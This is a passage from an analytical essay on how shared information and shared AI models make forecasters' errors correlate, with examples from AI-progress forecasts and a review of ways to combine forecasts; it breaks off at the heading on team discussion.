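This may be partly because some questions are hard for every model. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found a median chance-corrected agreement of 0.50 between models across nearly 28,000 test items. After an adjustment for each item's difficulty, the median correlation was about zero. The models still fail together on hard questions, but the result gives less reason to suspect that they share a hidden bias.

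Some recent models do seem to differ from the rest. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the forecasting company Mantic, compares models' forecasts on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4's were less like the others. The researchers tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among these four models and one they had trained themselves. On a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of the five by itself, so it apparently helped because it made different mistakes. The researchers give no margins of error, so some of the 1.7 points could be chance.

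Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Douven fitted a formula for combining the models' forecasts to older Manifold questions, then tested it on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. The formula tended to give more weight to models whose errors were less like the others' (rank correlation 0.48), while accuracy had little effect on the weights. With only 15 models, that pattern could be due to chance. The formula's average squared error was 0.241, much better than the 0.313 for a simple mean but only slightly better than the 0.25 anyone would get by answering 50% every time. The formula may have helped mainly by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

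Metaculus compares bot teams of different sizes in its spring 2026 tournament but doesn't report how correlated the bots' errors were. The best bot scored 4.5 points per question below a team of ten professional forecasters. Teams of two to ten bots were about two points behind the professionals, and larger teams did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer tournament the ten leading bots roughly tied with the professionals, trailing by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points.

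The weaker bots must have shared some errors, because independent errors would largely have cancelled. Suppose the ten best bots' errors each have a variance of 1, the other 264 have a variance of 4, and all the errors are independent and average zero. The error variance would then be 0.1 for the mean of the best ten and 0.014 for the mean of all 274, so adding the weaker bots should have helped a great deal. Perhaps many of them missed the same news or misread a question in the same way. In the spring, Metaculus itself ran 62 of the 173 bots, with largely the same prompt.

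### Better individual forecasts and a worse average

AI forecasts can still add something that a crowd lacks. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that their AI system was less accurate than prediction market prices, but that combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone. When members of a crowd consult AI, the effect on the crowd's forecast depends on whether they all bring in the same errors.

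Suppose 300 people make forecasts. Each person's error has a variance of 100, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1. They consult AI models whose errors have a variance of 60 and are unrelated to the people's own. Each person averages their own forecast with the model's.

| What the 300 people do | Error variance of each person | Error variance of the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Consult no AI | 100 | 10.3 |
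| All consult one model | 40 | 17.6 |
| Divide equally among three models with an error correlation of 0.77 | 40 | 15.3 |
| Divide equally among three models with independent errors | 40 | 7.6 |

In this example, everyone who consults a model becomes much more accurate. But when they all consult the same one, half of its error enters every forecast. The effective number of forecasters falls from 9.7 to 2.3, and the group's mean becomes less accurate. Switching some people to other models helps only a little if those models make similar errors. The correlation between the three models' errors would have to be below about 0.27 for the group to gain.

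The group could also gain if the AI were more accurate. With one model and equal weights, the group's mean improves whenever the model's error variance is less than three times that of the original mean, which here is about 31. A group that consults a model as accurate as its average would therefore do better, even though its members' errors would become more alike. The groups most at risk are those that consult a model more accurate than any one member but much less accurate than the members' average.

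### When people know that others use AI

*AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) adds AI to the model in which people take turns answering yes or no. Some people consult an AI that gives them all the same hint, and the others have separate private hints. Everyone knows how common AI use is, but not who uses it.

Suppose every hint is right 70% of the time, including the AI's, and the first two people, Ada and Ben, follow their own hints. Without AI, they agree 58% of the time, and they are right in 84.5% of those cases. If each has a 50% chance of using the AI's hint instead, they agree 68.5% of the time, because they sometimes have the same hint, but they are right in only 79% of those cases. Runs of agreement become more common, which Wang calls echo-herding, but people who know about the AI find them less persuasive, which Wang calls echo-discount. Someone who didn't know about the AI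 would trust the agreement too much.

Which effect matters more depends partly on how good the AI is. If its hint is less accurate than people's private hints, AI users start following the crowd before the others do, and nobody else learns what the AI's hint was. Once more than half of people use it, the crowd is more likely to settle on a wrong answer than without AI. With only a few AI users, the result depends on what undecided people do. If they toss a coin, a little AI use makes a wrong cascade less likely, because people trust early agreement less and keep using their own hints longer.

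If an AI is accurate enough, everyone ends up adopting its answer. When private hints are right 70% of the time, this happens if the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time, because its hint is then more reliable than two agreeing private ones. Sooner or later, an AI user either contradicts the crowd or confirms its answer, and the crowd settles on the AI's hint. The crowd is then wrong exactly as often as the AI, however many people have private evidence. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the crowd would be wrong 15% of the time, almost the same as the 15.5% without AI when undecided people follow their own hints.

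Between these cases, a better AI can make the crowd less accurate, because people may need to see fewer further answers that agree with the AI before they stop using their own hints. In Wang's example, where a tenth of the people use AI, a slight improvement in the AI raises the risk of a wrong cascade by about three percentage points at one level of accuracy and about four at another. The AI then has to become roughly four or five points more accurate to offset each increase.

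As in the model without AI, forecasters would avoid some of this by publishing their probabilities and reasons, especially if they also said which AI model they had consulted. Real users don't all get the same hint, since they use different AI models and ask different questions, though Spiro's results suggest that the answers may still have a lot in common.

### Models' attitudes to AGI

Forecasters who consult AI models about AI timelines could also pick up a shared bias if the models have similar attitudes to AGI. In *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues*, Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa (2025) gave seven language models, including GPT-4 and Bard, a questionnaire about their sentiment towards AGI. The models' answers were more optimistic than those of three groups of people. The paper appeared in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*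 in April 2026, but the research began in the autumn of 2023, according to *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* (2026), so current models may answer differently.

The result doesn't show that the models would give earlier dates for AGI, because a person can look forward to AGI without expecting it this century. A sentiment score also has no correct value, so the gap between models and people isn't a forecasting error by either.

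Such a difference might matter more for forecasts of how AGI will turn out. If many people asked models that emphasised the benefits, they might all lower their estimates of the risk of catastrophe without learning anything new. Researchers could test this by showing a model's answer, instead of the panel's median, to a random half of a panel such as LEAP. If they also asked about HLMI, they could see whether consulting AI makes people's timelines more alike.

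## Have AI forecasters been wrong in the same direction?

Many short-term forecasts about AI have now resolved, so we can check whether forecasters were wrong in the same direction. One set comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Most had heard about the survey on X or through the site's newsletter. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that Cotra, Greenblatt and Wildeford shared their own answers, so some of their followers may have taken part.

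Half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, 17 years earlier than the 2047 date from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Epoch AI reports that 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of that group had five years or less. One might expect such respondents to overestimate progress.

| Question | Level given at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
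|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 matches an engineer's reference solution | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard maths problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
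| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The outcome was above the median forecast on five questions and below it on two, but the differences on RE-Bench and FrontierMath were tiny.

The FrontierMath median was so accurate partly because it combined two groups of forecasts, one mostly too low and the other mostly too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 points too high.

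That announcement also affected the rankings. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came eighth among the 138 ranked forecasters who answered before o3 was announced, but 41st among all 413, so 33 of the 40 people ahead of him had answered after the announcement.

### Outdated starting figures

AI Digest gave all respondents the same recent results to start from, and some were out of date. It listed the best Cybench score as 35% because the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62%, which was 27 points above the supplied figure and 20 points too low. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, the median would have been 72%, or 10 points too low.

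The rest of the miss had other causes. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and found that some had not extended the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny.

The revenue figure was also too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated revenue at the end of 2024 to be $6.4 billion, not $4.7 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which would have reduced the miss by about 40%. The remaining $8.6 billion reflects growth that respondents didn't foresee, since revenue rose almost fivefold.

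Cotra forecast $17 billion and at first blamed a misunderstanding of the question, which asked for December's revenue multiplied by 12, not revenue for the whole year. Cotra then realised that this had made no difference, because the forecast came from multiplying the supplied figure by a growth rate. Anyone who worked this way carried the organisers' error into their own forecast, even if they never spoke to another forecaster.

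The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. An outdated figure can't explain this miss, because some respondents started from 55% when o3 had reportedly reached about 72%, which should have made their forecasts too low. Several respondents expected a high score for similar reasons: AI companies train their models to do well on this benchmark, and scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Both reasons were sensible, but they could lead everyone who relied on them to forecast too high.

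Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the seven questions, 77% of the ranges did contain it, so people were nearly as accurate as they expected to be. But the share varied from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Each question had more than 100 ranges, so if people's errors had been independent, the share should have stayed within about seven points of 80% on almost every question. Their errors on revenue were therefore correlated.

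### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from several groups with about 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main exception, and Todd found that what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, which Todd had joined in August 2025.

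| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most people: about 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI | Most people: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
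| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for FrontierMath as 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. AI had passed both scores by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR's May result was already close to the time-horizon forecasts with more than seven months of the year left.

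Todd chose which forecasts to compare, so this is not a complete record of any group. The misses also look worse in a table of single numbers than beside the ranges Todd gave. The outcomes fell within those ranges for three of Todd's five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were too low.

Todd traces many of the misses to uncertainty about one trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but progress followed the faster one.

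Cotra later faced the same choice. In January 2026, the METR time horizon at 50% success was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours to allow for a faster recent trend. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. By March, Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed more than 100 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

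Todd and Cotra could have made these similar mistakes without copying each other, since both had good reason to give the old rate some weight.

Todd also identified straight-line extrapolation from low benchmark scores as a mistake, one that other forecasters could easily have shared. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. If a score has risen from 5% to 10% in a year, someone who adds five points a year forecasts 20% two years later, while someone who expects it to keep doubling forecasts 40%. Todd had stopped making this mistake by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

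### A Millennium Prize problem

Forecasters were especially far off on mathematics. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that the work took as many as 10,000 AI agents.

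Other forecasts had looked much more optimistic than the researchers' median. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, a small prediction market, gave a 31% chance of a solution between 2025 and 2029. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so its answer could come later than the solution itself.

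But nearly all of these forecasts implied that a solution by September 2026 was unlikely. If the chance of a solution was the same every year, the researchers' median implies about 2% a year, the expert panel's forecast about 6% and the market's about 7%. Todd had given only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

The Navier–Stokes result alone doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, since things with a 7% chance do happen. But Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, which suggests that forecasters had misjudged AI's mathematical ability in general.

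### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tests forecasts over a longer period. Participants made their forecasts in 2022, and by 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and experts assigned to the AI results that occurred.

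| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. But both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, so they didn't expect too little of technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60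 million from experts.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all resolved questions. The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, so combining forecasts removed some errors. But the median did not beat a simple rule that extended past trends. The choice of questions favored that rule, because many concerned slow changes or rare events that didn't happen.

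### Twenty misses or one?

The AI questions in these records are closely related. Epoch AI notes that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. Some forecasters rely on this correlation, including Cotra, who forecast that an index of 37 benchmarks would reach 169 by the end of 2026 and used that number to estimate scores on individual benchmarks, such as about 85% on FrontierMath. If the index forecast is too low, most of the forecasts based on it will be too low as well.

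To see how much this matters, take 20 benchmark questions and divide the surprise on each into two parts:

Surprise on question i = T + eᵢ.

T is the part of the surprise that all the questions share, because AI as a whole improved faster or slower than people expected, and eᵢ is the part specific to one benchmark. If T and the eᵢ are independent, come from the same distribution and are equally likely to be positive or negative, then the forecasters are unbiased and the surprises on any two questions have a correlation of 0.5.

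All 20 forecasts are too low only if T is larger than all 20 values of −eᵢ. Since T and the 20 values come from the same distribution, each of the 21 numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is 1/21. By the same reasoning, all 20 forecasts are too high with probability 1/21. Unbiased forecasters would therefore miss all 20 questions on the same side almost 10% of the time. If the questions were independent, this would happen about once in 500,000 tries.

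Adding more questions from the same period does little to show whether forecasters are biased. Even with 100 questions, unbiased forecasters would miss all of them in the same direction about 2% of the time. Twenty underestimates from one period are good evidence that AI progressed faster than people expected in that period, but much weaker evidence that the same people will underestimate progress in the next one.

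The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If the four AI results in the tournament were independent, we could multiply their probabilities. Superforecasters would then have given all four a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and experts about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts' view by 65 to 1. At the other extreme, a single trend might determine all four results, so that any progress fast enough for an Olympiad gold would also produce the three benchmark scores. The probability of all four would then equal that of the gold medal alone, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, and the results would favour the experts' view by less than 4 to 1.

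Forecasts from more time periods would provide better evidence than forecasts on more benchmarks. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money had also underestimated progress on benchmarks. By contrast, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from the 2016 AI Impacts survey about seven years later and judged that the researchers had got the pace "just right". There are few periods to compare, and some overlap because the tournament that began in 2022, the AI Digest survey and LEAP all include results from 2025. We may therefore have only a handful of independent observations of whether forecasters underestimate AI progress.

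### Forecasts that were too early

Some forecasters instead overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, *AI 2027*. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated progress on this benchmark.

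For revenue, by contrast, even *AI 2027* forecast too little growth. In its scenario, the leading company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd, who forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may turn out to be an exception. Several groups with very different views of AI had therefore underestimated revenue growth, although they were all forecasting the same few companies.

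Company leaders have also made forecasts that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four misses among five settled predictions. The misses include Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site collects "the loudest public predictions", so it probably includes more bold claims than a fair sample would. Company leaders share an interest in sounding optimistic, which could push their errors in one direction even if none of them listened to the others.

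Individual forecasters have not always guessed too low either. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, overestimated most of its benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue, then underestimated the time horizon the following year. Staff at the AI Futures Project did well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, but Kokotajlo's worst result was on RE-Bench, where his forecast was too high.

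Whether a forecast was too low can also depend on which outcome we compare it with. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the METR time horizon with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success. The METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A forecast could therefore have been too low for METR's own tasks but much too high for real research tasks.

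For the same reason, a good record of forecasting benchmarks doesn't establish whose AI timeline is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). A person may expect HLMI late because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, or because they think high scores will have little effect on real work.

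The tournament likewise found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views of the risks by 2100. Its next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

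## How should forecasts be combined when forecasters share information?

Suppose twelve people forecast the year high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Nine of them use the same published model and say 2029. The other three work from different evidence and say 2033, 2036 and 2040. The plain mean is 2030.8. If we treat the nine as one source and weight the four sources equally, the mean is 2034.5.

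The later date avoids counting the model nine times, but it isn't necessarily better. The model's weight should depend on how accurate it is, not on how many people use it. If the four sources' errors are independent and average zero, the best weights are inversely proportional to their error variances.

| Model's typical error, compared with each other source's | Weight on the model | Combined forecast |
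|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 8% | 2035.8 |
| The same | 25% | 2034.5 |
| Half as large | 57% | 2032.1 |
| A third as large | 75% | 2030.8 |

So the plain mean is right if the model's typical error is a third of everyone else's. That could be true if the nine users compared several models and independently concluded that this one was by far the best. It's less likely if they chose it because it was famous and easy to run.

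We also have to decide what counts as a source. If the people who said 2036 and 2040 both started from the same survey, there are only three sources, and weighting them equally gives an average of 2033.3. If the nine had put their own inputs into the model and got dates from 2026 to 2032, their forecasts would include some of their own judgement, which we would lose by counting them as one source. Using medians doesn't avoid the problem, because the median of the twelve forecasts is 2029 and the median of the four sources is 2034.5.

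### Weights based on past errors

With enough resolved questions, we could estimate the weights from people's errors. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace this method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. It chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the smallest error variance:

Weights = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1).

Here Σ is the matrix of the forecasters' error variances and covariances, and 1 is a column of ones. For two people with typical errors a and b and error correlation r, this becomes

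Weight on the first person = (b² − r·a·b) / (a² + b² − 2r·a·b).

Suppose Iris's typical error is 5 years, Hugo's is 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Iris's weight is 60/45, or 1.33, and Hugo's is −0.33. If Iris says 2035 and Hugo says 2041, the combined forecast is 2033, which is earlier than either.

Hugo's negative weight makes sense because when Iris's forecast is a year too late, his is on average 1.6 years too late. If his date is later than hers, that suggests hers is also too late. Giving his forecast a negative weight cuts the error variance from 25 for Iris alone to 20. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) explains that the less accurate source gets a negative weight when the correlation is higher than the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, which is 0.5 for Iris and Hugo.

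In practice we have to estimate the typical errors and the correlation, and small mistakes in these estimates can change the weights drastically. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, found that negative weights emerge when people combine highly correlated forecasts with similar variances, and that the estimated weights are then very imprecise. Suppose two people's errors have a correlation of 0.98. If the first person has a typical error of 10 years and the second 10.5, the first person's weight is 1.65. If the second person's typical error is 9.5, the first person's weight is −0.70. With 20 resolved questions, the typical errors of two equally accurate people with this correlation would appear to differ by at least 5% about a quarter of the time.

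The number of variances and covariances to estimate also grows quickly with the number of forecasters. Twelve forecasters have 78, and the 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have 14,365. Only 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by 2025. With fewer resolved questions than forecasters, the formula doesn't give a unique answer unless we add assumptions.

Simple averages often beat elaborate weights that should be better in theory, a pattern that Wang and colleagues, like others, call the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 time series, a simple equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. The usual explanation is that the best weights are often close to equal, so the possible gain from using them is smaller than the error from estimating them. Equal weights are exactly right if all forecasters have the same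 error variance and every pair of forecasters has the same error correlation.

Some methods compromise between equal and fully estimated weights. One forbids negative weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) shows that in a simple case this is equivalent to lowering the estimated covariances of any forecaster who would otherwise have received a negative weight. Another method estimates each person's accuracy but uses a single correlation for all pairs. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* reports that this beat other methods on economic and experimental forecasts with short records. But a single correlation would miss the main feature of the twelve-person example, in which nine people agree because they share a model and the other three don't.

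Reweighting also can't remove an error that everyone shares. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) instead adjusts the combined forecast for its own recent errors, and finds that this can help more than combining the forecasts did. If a combined forecast of AI revenue was $10 billion too low last year, and half of such an error usually persists, we would add $5 billion this year. This method needs a series of similar forecasts, which we have for revenue but not for HLMI. It can also make the forecast worse if the trend changes just after we have learned to correct for it.

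### Extremizing

Probabilities need a different kind of adjustment. An ordinary average can't be higher than the highest forecast, but the group's combined evidence may justify a higher probability.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* illustrates this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each correctly says there is a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should be 2/3. If they saw different flips, it should be 4/5. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so we can't choose between these answers without knowing whether they saw the same flip. For this reason, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* that we should combine people's evidence and not just their probabilities.

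Moving a combined probability away from 50% and towards 0% or 100% is called extremizing. How far to move it depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In the model from *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, many small pieces of evidence together decide the outcome, and the probability starts at 50%. Each of n people knows a fraction d of the evidence, and any two people have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. We convert the average forecast to a distance from the middle of a normal curve, on which 60% is 0.253 standard deviations, and multiply that distance by

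Factor = k·√(1 − d) / √(1 − k·d), where k = n / (1 + (n − 1)·λ).

The formula for k is the one for the effective number of forecasters, with shared evidence in place of error correlation. If five people each know a tenth of the evidence and all say 60%, the results are as follows:

| Share of evidence that any two people have in common | Factor | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 60% |
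| 80% | 1.2 | 62% |
| Half | 1.7 | 67% |
| 20% | 3.1 | 78% |
| None | 6.7 | 96% |

Five forecasts of 60% justify a combined forecast of little more than 60% if the forecasters all read the same benchmark results, but could justify a much higher one if each forecaster had separate evidence.

The researchers tried their method on 44 superforecasters' answers to 123 geopolitical questions, estimating the overlap in their information from the forecasts themselves. Its average squared error was 0.123, compared with 0.132 for the plain mean. They report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, because the members have already shared what they know. Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026), in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, compared methods for combining 85 people's answers to 180 questions. Methods that treated the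 forecasts as independent were overconfident, and a model that allowed for correlation was more accurate.

Some extremizing can make sense even when everyone has the same evidence. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that random errors tend to pull the mean towards 50%, because forecasts near 0% or 100% have more room to err towards the middle than towards the extreme. Suppose the evidence supports 98%, which is odds of 49 to 1. One person overstates the odds fourfold and says 99.5%, and another understates them fourfold and says 92.5%. Their mean is 96%. The median of a larger group avoids this problem, so the main reason left to extremize a median is that forecasters have separate evidence.

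*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) explains that forecasts should be pushed away from the probability people would have given before seeing their evidence, not always away from 50%. Suppose that, without any special knowledge, the chance of AI solving a particular famous problem next year is 2%, and two people with separate evidence each say 10%. Each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 5.4, so the two forecasts together justify about 38%. Extremizing away from 50% by squaring the odds of the 10% forecast would instead give 1.2%. Similarly, if everyone starts from 2045 and separate evidence moves each person to 2040, the combined date should be earlier than 2040.

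For AI timelines, we don't know the starting probability or how much information forecasters share. One common method raises the combined odds to the power that would have worked best on past questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that this power is one more thing people can get wrong. A power that suited geopolitical questions may not suit forecasts of HLMI, because those forecasters may share much more of their evidence.

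The averaging method also affects how much extremizing is still needed. Adamczewski compares the plain mean with the geometric mean of odds, which gives very low and very high probabilities more influence. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the plain mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the lower forecast is 0.1% instead, the plain mean hardly changes, but the geometric result falls to 1%. This drop is sensible only if the person who forecast 0.1% had strong evidence. In the AI Impacts survey, so many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year that the geometric method does not work.

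### Pivoting

Extremizing requires someone to guess how much evidence forecasters share. Palley and Soll's method, pivoting, instead uses people's guesses about one another's forecasts to correct the average. If f is the average forecast and g is the average guess, the simplest version is

Minimal pivot = f + (f − g) = 2f − g.

An example shows why this helps. A large panel has shared evidence that points to 2040 and private evidence that varies but points to 2030 on average. If the members weight the two equally and reason as Lena and Raj did, their forecasts average 2035 and their guesses average 2037.5.

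The panel is large, so the errors in its private evidence mostly cancel, and 2030 is a very good estimate. The shared evidence is only one piece and should get almost no weight, but it gets half the weight in the panel's average. The minimal pivot moves the forecast from 2035 to 2032.5.

The full correction divides f − g by the average weight people put on private evidence. Here that is 0.5, so the result is 2030. But we would normally have to estimate the weight, and if we thought it was 0.1, we would get 2010. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes a fixed correction that is twice the minimal one:

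Neutral pivot = f + 2(f − g) = 3f − 2g.

In Palley and Soll's model, this is the largest fixed correction that never makes a large crowd's forecast less accurate on average than the plain mean. It also gives 2030 in this example.

Rilling compared the methods on twelve datasets from earlier experiments. Four of them show how much the gains varied. The figures are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

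| What people estimated | Plain mean | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Prices of groceries | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Chance of heads for biased coins, when everyone saw some private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Winners of college basketball games, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

The neutral pivot beat the plain mean on all twelve, though on two the difference could easily be due to chance. It did badly in crowds of about five, where one odd answer can change f − g a lot.

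Pivoting can also fail to correct for beliefs that people share without recognising them as shared evidence. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll describe an experiment with 72 biased coins in which people's forecasts and their guesses about others' forecasts were both too close to 50%. Palley and Soll think some participants expected coins to be fair. The minimal pivot helped most for coins that were close to fair and least for strongly biased ones.

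AI forecasters might guess one another's answers in a way that violates the assumptions behind pivoting. Suppose a panel's average date for HLMI is 2040, and its members guess that the others will say 2047 because they remember that date from an old survey. The minimal pivot would give 2033 and the neutral pivot 2026, even though the gap between 2040 and 2047 comes from the survey's age and not from private evidence. If everyone relies on the same mistaken model and knows that the others do too, the panel's average forecast equals its average guess of the others' forecasts, so pivoting changes nothing.

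### Collecting forecasts

Organisers can avoid some of these problems by collecting more than one number from each person, starting with a private answer recorded before any discussion, while people's evidence is still separate. The drawback is that people who have already formed an opinion tend to give too little weight to others' opinions. Yaniv (2012) reports that consulting others still makes them more accurate, but less than it could. Organisers can avoid this loss by averaging the first answers themselves.

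They can also ask each person for both an independent impression and a final view. This would reveal the deference that Sam Clarke worried about. If the nine model users in the first example had independent impressions averaging 2035, we would learn that the model had moved them six years, and we could count the model once and their own judgement separately. A combined forecast would use the impressions, though the final view is the one to use for a single person's best guess. But people can't always tell what they would have thought without hearing from others.

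Asking forecasters to name their sources also helps, but a list of sources doesn't show how much each one mattered. It might be more revealing to ask how their median would change if the METR time horizon were doubling half as fast as METR estimates. Someone whose median would move by ten years depends heavily on METR's data, even if they never cite it, while someone whose median would move by one year doesn't. Organisers could use the answers to group forecasters, as in the example with nine users of one model.

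### Discussion in teams

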